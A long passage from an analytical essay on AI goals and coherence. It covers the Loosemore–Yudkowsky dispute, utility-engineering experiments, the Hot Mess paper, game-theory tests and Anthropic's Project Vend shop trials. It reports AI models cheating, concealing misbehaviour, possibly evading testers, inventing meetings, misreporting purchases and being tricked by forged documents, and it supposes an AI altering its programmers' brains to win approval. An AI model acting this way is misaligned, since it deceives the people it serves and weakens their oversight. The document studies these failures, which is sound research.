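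He quotes an earlier objection of the same kind by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Eliezer Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learns to value smiling faces from photographs and then fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard replied that a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy would surely be able to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

Loosemore believes his opponents are picturing a machine that reasons with explicit statements and acts to maximise a number, so that one badly written goal could be disastrous. He prefers designs in which many weak constraints influence one another, as he thinks they do in the brain, because no single goal would then have so much control. He points out that nobody had built a human-level machine of the first kind, while there were about seven billion human brains.

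Today's language models are in some ways closer to his preferred design, since their knowledge is spread over a huge set of numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated anyway, so moving away from explicit logic isn't enough to prevent this. But language models are an imperfect test of his proposal, because their developers still train them to increase a reward.

### Knowing what somebody meant

The usual reply to Loosemore is that knowing what people meant is different from trying to do it. Rob Bensinger sums this up in the title of his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. An accountant, for example, may know exactly what lawmakers intended a tax rule to do and still use a loophole in its wording. Others may disapprove, but the accountant hasn't misunderstood the rule or contradicted herself.

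The same could be true of the machine with the drips. It could believe that its makers wanted people to lead good lives, and also that drips would score highest on the measure that determines its actions. These beliefs are consistent because both can be true. As Harman argued about reasoning in general, facts alone don't determine what anyone should intend to do.

Loosemore's argument is persuasive when the machine has made a factual mistake. Suppose it aims to make people happy and expects the drips to do so for decades, when in fact they would soon stop working. It then has good reason to listen to its programmers' warning. But suppose the programmers gave it the wrong measure of happiness, and it has correctly calculated that drips would maximise that measure. The mistake is then the programmers', and the machine could admit that its reasoning is fallible without finding an error in its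 calculation. The programmers in Loosemore's imaginary conversation treat these two kinds of mistake as one.

In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky made the related point that a machine will correct a badly written goal only if some part of its design makes it do so. He thought people tend to imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads the program's code and fixes the programmer's mistakes, but a machine has no separate self that can overrule its code out of kindness.

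Loosemore answers that programmers could supply such a part by adding code that checks the machine's plans against what they say they want. Yudkowsky thought this was an excellent idea but warned that if the machine aimed to make its programmers as satisfied as possible, altering their brains might satisfy them more than any improvement to the code. Loosemore objects that the machine was supposed to consult the programmers first, which should have prevented it from altering their brains.

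Loosemore's objection works if the check blocks every action the programmers haven't approved. But if their approval is just another quantity for the machine to increase, the objection fails, because the machine then has a reason to get approval by whatever means are most effective. So whether his safeguard works depends on how people build it, not just on how intelligent the machine is.

### The premise that decides the dispute

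Loosemore's argument depends on the premise that an intelligent machine's understanding of its makers' intentions would control what it does. If so, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would probably reject the drips. Otherwise, greater intelligence might only make the machine better at carrying out the plan. Logic can't settle whether the premise is true, because a machine could be consistent either way.

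The premise is more plausible when people state a machine's aim in ordinary language and the machine has to interpret it. A machine that took "make people happy" to mean "give everyone a drip" would have misunderstood the request, and more intelligence should help it understand. The premise is less plausible when a score shapes the machine's behaviour directly. Developers give language models instructions in words but also train them with rewards, and the two may conflict.

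The boat is only weak evidence against Loosemore. It shows that a system can become skilled at earning a reward without learning what the people who set the reward wanted. But he was writing about machines that understand what people want, and the boat had no such understanding to act on or ignore.

KataGo is better evidence against Hibbard's objection. It can defeat any professional in an ordinary even game, yet it has missed dangers that an amateur can see, so great ability doesn't rule out gross errors. It also shows why a system might not be helped much by knowing that it is fallible. The system would still have to suspect the particular position it was misjudging, and nothing in KataGo's estimates indicated a problem. Loosemore could fairly reply that KataGo only plays Go, and that a machine with broader knowledge might notice what KataGo misses.

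GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the kind of machine in dispute, because it can understand instructions and sometimes breaks them anyway. METR also lists "concealing misbehavior" among the tendencies it saw in its own tests or learned about from OpenAI. Concealment suggests that the model had some representation of what people would object to, though it could also have been imitating behaviour from its training data. If it did have information about what people wanted, that information didn't control its actions. This would count against Loosemore's premise for present models, but it couldn't show what a far more intelligent machine would do.

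METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI and outside testers had detected the misbehaviour, since this suggests they would also notice something worse. It warned that if later models appear to misbehave much less, testers might not be able to tell whether the models have better aims or have learned to avoid detection.

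## Repeated choices: do a model's answers fit together?

The boat had coherent preferences because its programmers trained it on a single score. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people who want different things, and then from rewards for many kinds of tasks, so its choices may not fit a single ranking. Researchers test whether they do by giving a model many choices and comparing its answers.

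### How a cycle costs money

A reasonable-sounding rule can produce cyclic preferences like those of the woman with the three drinks. Suppose an AI agent that books hotels picks the cheaper of two rooms unless the other is rated at least half a star higher.

| Hotel | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey | £80 | 3.9 |
| Bridge | £90 | 4.2 |
| Castle | £100 | 4.5 |

The agent prefers the Abbey to the Bridge and the Bridge to the Castle, because in each pair the ratings are close and the preferred hotel is cheaper. But it prefers the Castle to the Abbey, whose rating is 0.6 lower. If it has a room at the Castle and each change of booking costs £2, it will switch to the Bridge, then to the Abbey, then back to the Castle. The price differences cancel out, so it ends up with the same room and £6 less. It could remember its earlier bookings and refuse the third switch, but then it would turn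 down a room it prefers.

No utility scale can describe these choices. Such a scale gives each option a number, and the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. Here the Abbey's number would have to be higher than the Bridge's, the Bridge's higher than the Castle's, and the Castle's higher than the Abbey's.

An agent's preferences over a finite list of options can be put on a numerical scale if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 300, 20 and 1.

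A further condition applies to gambles. An agent has the expected utility property if its utility for a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose getting £100 has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0. If an agent with this property is indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing, £40 must have a utility of 0.5.

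People make cyclic choices too. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose between pairs of gambles from a series of five. Along the series, the prize fell from $5 to $4 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Several participants preferred the larger prize between adjacent gambles, since the chances looked almost the same, but preferred the better chance between the first gamble and the last. Tversky had picked participants who seemed likely to do this, so his experiment shows that such cycles occur but not how common they are.

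### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes and combined the results.

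Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected which ones to ask about. It concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in utility and that it had not yet compared often. The researchers then fitted a scale on which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

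Here $d = \mu_x-\mu_y$ is the difference between the two averages, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. The scale therefore allows answers to vary from run to run.

The researchers tested each scale by using it to predict choices they had left out when fitting it. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, which also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million groups of three, so even if only one in a thousand were cyclic, a trader could exploit about 20,000 of them.

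More capable models also came closer to the expected utility property. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option their own utility scale ranked highest more than 60% of the time. So the scale predicts many choices outside the original format, but far from all.

One of the findings suggests a kind of incoherence that a search for cycles would miss. The researchers had models choose between $1,000 immediately and other sums later. For GPT-4o, the value of a delayed sum fell steeply at first and then more slowly, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, which is also common in people. A simple formula for the present value of a sum $A$ after $n$ months is

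$$V = \frac{A}{1+kn}$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.5. An agent will then choose $1,000 now over $1,300 in a month, which is worth only $867 to it. If both payments are delayed by another year, they are worth $143 and $173 to the agent, so it prefers the larger one. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future. They tested only choices that included an immediate payment, so they did not check whether GPT-4o's preferences reverse in this way.

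### Ten lives for one

Coherent preferences can still be bad ones, and Mazeika and colleagues describe some of those they found as shocking. They compared GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives in different countries by fitting a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

The researchers then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly 10 American lives. They also ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly. In another test, larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed.

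An exchange rate can make a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same $a$, and the utility of one life is higher by $d$ in the first country. One life there then has the same utility as $e^{d/a}$ lives in the second. If $d$ is 0.23 and $a$ is 1, the rate is about 1.3. If $a$ is 0.1, the rate is about 10, although the preference between countries hasn't changed. A rate of 10 to 1 could therefore mean that nationality has a large effect on the model's utilities, or that the number of people who live has a very small one. Either would be a serious fault in a system that advises on emergency aid.

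### Changing the question

In the original comparison, GPT-4o had to choose one group of people over the other, with no option to say that their lives were equally valuable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time.

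Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed that a model's choice between options of similar value can depend on their order. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever was option A. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and the car over $1,000. The researchers argue that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference. Their evidence is that the fitted scales predict choices better when the answers from both orders are combined. But combining them would cancel out any habit of favouring a letter, whatever its cause, so the better predictions don't show that the habit expresses indifference.

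The neutral ratings do not prove that GPT-4o treats countries equally, either. A manager might rate a man and a woman equally on every form and still hire the man whenever there is only one job. Training may have taught GPT-4o that "no preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about the value of human lives.

Still, breaking ties in favour of one country is very different from trading ten lives for one. An experimenter could test which a model is doing by asking it to choose between saving one life in Japan and five in the United States, with a neutral option. A model that only breaks ties would save the five, while one that valued lives at 10 to 1 would save the one. Khan and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their retest doesn't show which it was doing.

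They also tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion-survey questions. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or having the models reply with a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In another experiment, the models rated job application letters rewritten to express contrasting values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach.

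These results seem to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' checks. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, renamed the options or inserted long software logs. But their outcomes included some that almost anyone would rank near the top or bottom, such as receiving $500,000 or the asteroid. Two rankings that agree about such extremes will correlate strongly even if they disagree about many options that are close in value. Opinion surveys probably contain more of these close choices. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged out the effect of the order of options, whereas Khan and colleagues set out to measure it.

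Mazeika and colleagues' design can show that a model's answers to one type of question fit a single scale, but not that the model would follow this scale when its choices had consequences or when it was free not to choose. Khan and colleagues' design can show that a particular result depends on how the experimenter asks. This doesn't rule out stable preferences, and the researchers accept that some may be stable in narrow circumstances. Nor does it show that models are less stable than people, because the researchers took many of their changes from studies of how question design affects people but did not test people on the same changes.

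### Wrong in the same way or differently each time

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, but the variation between those answers also matters. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a part that varies between runs, called variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose two models answer the same ten multiple-choice questions many times. Each question has four options, and both models are right 70% of the time. Model A always gets the same seven questions right, and on each of the other three it picks the same wrong option every time. On each question, Model B picks the right option in 70% of its attempts and each of the three wrong options in 10%.

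To calculate the two parts, write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The error is the squared distance from the correct answer, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Both models have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Model A's answers never vary, so its whole error is systematic. If the first option is correct, Model B's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), while the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Its systematic part is therefore

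$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-0.7)^2 + 3\times 0.1^2 = 0.12$$

The remaining 0.48 is variance, which makes up 80% of Model B's error and none of Model A's. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. They mainly used a different formula, based on probabilities, but report similar results with this one.

The split affects how the mistakes can be reduced. If a program asks Model B each question many times and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly get all ten questions right. With Model A, it will still get three wrong. Hägele and colleagues tried a similar method with OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. However, an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email can't undo the action and average over several attempts.

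### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Yet when they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is struggling with a question than a cause of its inconsistency.

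Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than how to get there steadily.

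Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and they may have had in mind a different kind of coherence from the one the formula measures.

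The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for systems that developers have trained on the wrong goal. The boat's circling of the lagoon, for example, would count mostly as bias.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found that they sometimes were not. The findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things. If a model chooses a kayak over a horse in 60% of runs, Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a weak preference and check whether it fits the model's other preferences. Hägele and colleagues measure how much the answers to a single question vary. Model B's answers vary constantly, but its most frequent answers are all correct and could fit together perfectly.

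### Arguments over the word "incoherence"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper confuses its technical definition of incoherence with the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent because its answers have no variance. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted this point in his reply.

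A nearly perfect model can also count as almost completely incoherent. If its bias is 0.000001 and its variance 0.001, its error is tiny, but variance makes up more than 99.9% of it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be reassuring, because such a model would be less likely to pursue the same wrong goal from one occasion to the next. That is reasonable for errors that really are random, but it depends on the bias being small. A high share of variance alone doesn't guarantee a small bias, because when the total error is large, even a small share of it can be a large bias.

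In the discussion of *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", and a later version changed it to "error-incoherence".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the main finding. On some questions, a long argument may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model was reasoning, so the pattern would come from the questions. This objection weakens the claim that models themselves become less coherent as they reason, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when to expect inconsistent answers. *The Hot Mess paper conflates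 three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Answering exam questions is also very different from pursuing goals. Hägele and colleagues could calculate bias only for tasks with a known right answer. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied. A model with a hidden aim might vary its behaviour to avoid detection, so inconsistent actions would not prove that it had no aim.

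### Rules of thumb in two games

A model can also be too consistent if it keeps following one rule when the situation calls for another. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with people from earlier experiments on rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma.

In their version of rock-paper-scissors, winning with rock earned 4 points and left the loser with none. Any other win earned 3 points and gave the loser 1, and a tie gave each player 2. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who does this, rock earns an average of

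$$\tfrac14\times 2+\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac14\times 4=2$$

Rock, paper and scissors each earn 2 points per round against the opponent, so it has no weakness to exploit. But both people and models tended to play each move about a third of the time, and always playing rock against someone who does that earns about 2.33 points per round.

Many players also let the last result influence their next move. The researchers found a significant effect in 36 of 90 people and 63 of 126 model runs. People's habits varied, but the models mostly shared one. After a loss, many of them usually played the move that would have won that round. For instance, after losing with rock against paper, they switched to scissors.

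The researchers then tested this habit against two simple programs. The first usually repeats a winning move, so after winning with paper it plays paper again and loses to the model's scissors. The second usually switches to the move that its winning move beats, so after winning with paper it plays rock, which beats the model's scissors. If the second program and the model both keep to their habits, the model keeps losing.

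| Opponent | People's average wins minus losses | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats a winning move | +2.01 | +4.50 |
| Usually switches after winning | +6.42 | −6.44 |

People adapted to the second program, but the models hardly did. DeepSeek-R1, which is built to reason at length, did worst against it, with about 20 more losses than wins. Excluding DeepSeek-R1 would raise the models' average to about −3.7, which narrows the gap with people but doesn't change the general result.

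In the prisoner's dilemma, some players knew how many rounds they would play. Others knew only the chance that the game would continue after each round.

| What players knew | People who cooperated | Models that cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The game lasts one round | 10% | 16% |
| 0% chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27% | 38% |
| 75% chance of another round | 38% | 38% |

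The first two rows describe the same situation in different words. People cooperated about equally often in both, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future triggers cooperation in models whether or not continuing is possible. In their results for individual models, this effect appeared mostly in Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 37.5% to 100%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 25% to 62.5%. The other four models averaged about 9% in both conditions, much like people.

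Zheng and colleagues conclude that models use human rules of thumb but apply them more rigidly. The best evidence for this comes from the games against the second program, where the models kept to a losing habit. The evidence that models vary less than people is weaker, because the study compared ninety different people with repeated runs of only six models, which are more like six people playing many times. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* reports that some newer models can exploit predictable opponents in rock-paper-scissors better than people do, so this rigidity may not be a lasting feature of language models.

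## Claude as shopkeeper: practical judgement over weeks

A shopkeeper's decisions have lasting effects, unlike a round of rock-paper-scissors. Stock bought on Monday uses up money needed on Friday, and a customer who gets one discount will probably ask for another. In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that the company would not hire the model to do this work.

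### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The researchers called the shopkeeping version of Claude "Claudius". They instructed it to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and selling them, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It started with about $1,000. Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth covers 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

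Claudius chose the products, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose employees stocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesalers, though the set-up did not reveal this to Claudius. Anthropic's staff could write to Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service, to ask for products, report problems or haggle. The shop's full history was too long for Claudius's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, so it had tools for keeping notes.

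### Good service, bad business

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. After an employee suggested taking orders in advance, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It monitored its stock and reordered when supplies ran low. It refused when staff tried to get it to sell sensitive items and explain how to make harmful substances.

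Claudius's business decisions were much worse. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online in the United States for $15. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

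An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and soon others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. These sales caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and some free items. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, even though they made up 99% of its customers, as one of them pointed out. At 25% off, a shop loses money on anything priced less than a third above cost. For example, an item that cost $10 and was priced at $13 would sell for $9.75. Claudius called the employee's objection an excellent point and announced that it would stop using discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

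By the end of the trial, the shop's net worth had fallen to just under $800. The profit on the Irn-Bru, about $85 before delivery, would have covered two-fifths of the loss.

### A blue blazer and a red tie

Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, though nobody called Sarah worked there. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the TV cartoon.

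The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After they pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to work.

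The invented meeting made Claudius's claims consistent with its being a language model, much as Claude's invented account of carrying the 1 fitted the right answer to 36 + 59. Both accounts were consistent but false. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how it ended. Some of what Claudius had been told about its set-up was misleading, such as that it was using email when it was using Slack. One possible explanation is that once Claudius had written something only a person could truthfully write, it became more likely to keep writing as a person, but nobody tested this.

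### Eager to please, or badly equipped?

Anthropic speculated in its first report, and suspected in its second, that Claude gave in to customers because its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant. This fits the discounts and free items but not the Irn-Bru, since accepting that offer would have both pleased the customer and made a profit. Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same shop to versions of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training, which Anthropic didn't do.

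A second explanation is that Claudius lacked the right tools. A shopkeeper who can't easily look up what an item cost is more likely to sell it at a loss, and one without customer records may not notice repeated requests for discounts. But Claudius didn't need a tool to see that $100 is more than $15, or that few people will pay for a drink they can get free from the next fridge. Anthropic thinks better tools and instructions would very likely have prevented many of the mistakes, but it did not test these changes one at a time.

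Anthropic also mentions that memory was a serious problem. Backlund and Petersson (2025), the two founders of Andon Labs, had already examined this explanation in a simulation called *Vending-Bench*. Nine models each ran an imaginary vending machine five times, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The models could keep notes but could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history.

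Backlund and Petersson conclude that the growing amount of text can't fully explain the failures. If it did, models should have stopped making sales while the visible history was still getting longer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after that history reached its limit. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the limit was reached and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

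That evidence is weaker than it looks. The low correlation depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to about 0.81 without it. Once a model reaches the limit, it also loses the oldest part of its history, so a later failure could come from missing information. In a more direct test, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history, which counts against this explanation. But the test used one small model, with only five runs for each setting.

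The records of the failed runs suggest a different cause. The model still had the supplier's email, but it drew a wrong conclusion from it and then reasoned from that conclusion. The email would give an expected delivery date, and the model would assume the goods had arrived on the morning of that date, although they might come later in the day. Its attempt to stock the machine then failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The charge would have been suspicious if the business had closed, but it was still open.

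Giving a model a way to take notes doesn't ensure that it uses them, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long summaries of each day's business but never read them.

### Checklists and a chief executive

In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had customer records, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had new instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both were more realistic. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and Claudius expanded to New York and London.

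Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, but it altered the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so it couldn't measure how much each contributed. The staff buying from Claudius had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts, which would have helped the shop even with the old model.

Two other agents joined the business. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of them profitable. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, was supposed to impose discipline. After it arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some nights Claudius and Seymour Cash exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Seymour Cash also made an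 arithmetic mistake in a business message, where it subtracted revenue of $2,649.20 from a target of $15,000 and got $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive. The chief executive and the shopkeeper were AI agents using the same model, so they shared many weaknesses and the chief executive provided little independent checking.

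Both agents were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions that an employee wanted to buy in January, until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know that law, but Claudius's response to reports of shoplifting is harder to excuse. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though nobody knew who they were, and then offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

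### Seventy journalists

The Wall Street Journal tried both versions in its newsroom over three weeks in late 2025, and Joanna Stern described the results in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it, but then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

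The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, refused price cuts at first. Then a journalist produced forged board papers suspending the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. The agents discussed the papers, accepted them and made everything free again. Obeying the papers might have been reasonable if they had been real, but the agents were wrong to trust a document from somebody who stood to gain from it.

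Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window had filled up. This is conjecture, and the effect of a full context window is hard to separate from that of persistent pressure, since every attempt at persuasion also adds text. The trial also doesn't rule out that the newer version was better, because it faced journalists who already had a week's practice.

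Andon Labs gave an agent called Vendo to about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference in 2026. Vendo rejected a forged letter, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that it lost track of several orders when dozens arrived at once. It recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said such agents do well with a single task but struggle with a hundred in parallel. He also said he didn't think humans could do much better than Anthropic's office machine. He has an obvious interest in that claim and gave no figures to support it.

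### From the office to the high street

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. An agent named Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages it. Luna had a budget of $100,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, found decorators and hired two people. But SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to persuade one of the employees to come in at the last minute.

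Later scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on reporting by The New York Times, adds that Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale in the shop. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Most managers would have dismissed the worker by then, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first had to be reminded of the policy it had written.

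Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of what followed. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. As in the car wash example, each plan ignored a requirement that nobody had thought to state. Mona could recruit staff but still made these mistakes, which is another example of jagged intelligence.

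Andon Market lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna estimated that it needed to make around $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) suggests that in September it had no customers and was still losing money fast. These losses are an imperfect measure of Luna's judgement, because the rent alone is about $250 a day and the founders, who describe the shop as a way to find out where AI managers fail, said they didn't expect much profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs.

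### Would a human novice do better?

A single trial can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Claude's errors can vary between runs, so a second month with the same instructions might have gone quite differently. Unlike ordinary customers, many of Anthropic's staff were also trying to make Claudius misbehave, so the losses from discounts are weak evidence of how it would do in a normal office. The refused Irn-Bru offer and the invented payment account are better evidence of poor judgement, because no customer had to trick Claudius into either mistake.

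The final balance is also a poor guide to what went wrong. *AutoVend* (2026) makes this point about simulated businesses and lists newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions. In Anthropic's shop, the loss from one bad purchase of metal cubes could hide weeks of competent work.

Anthropic writes that Claudius did worse than one would expect of a human manager, but no human ran the shop under the same conditions. Backlund and Petersson did have a person run the business in their simulation, someone with no prior knowledge of the task who used the same text-based tools as the models for five hours.

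| Who ran the simulated machine | Runs | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Human novice | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335 | $266 |

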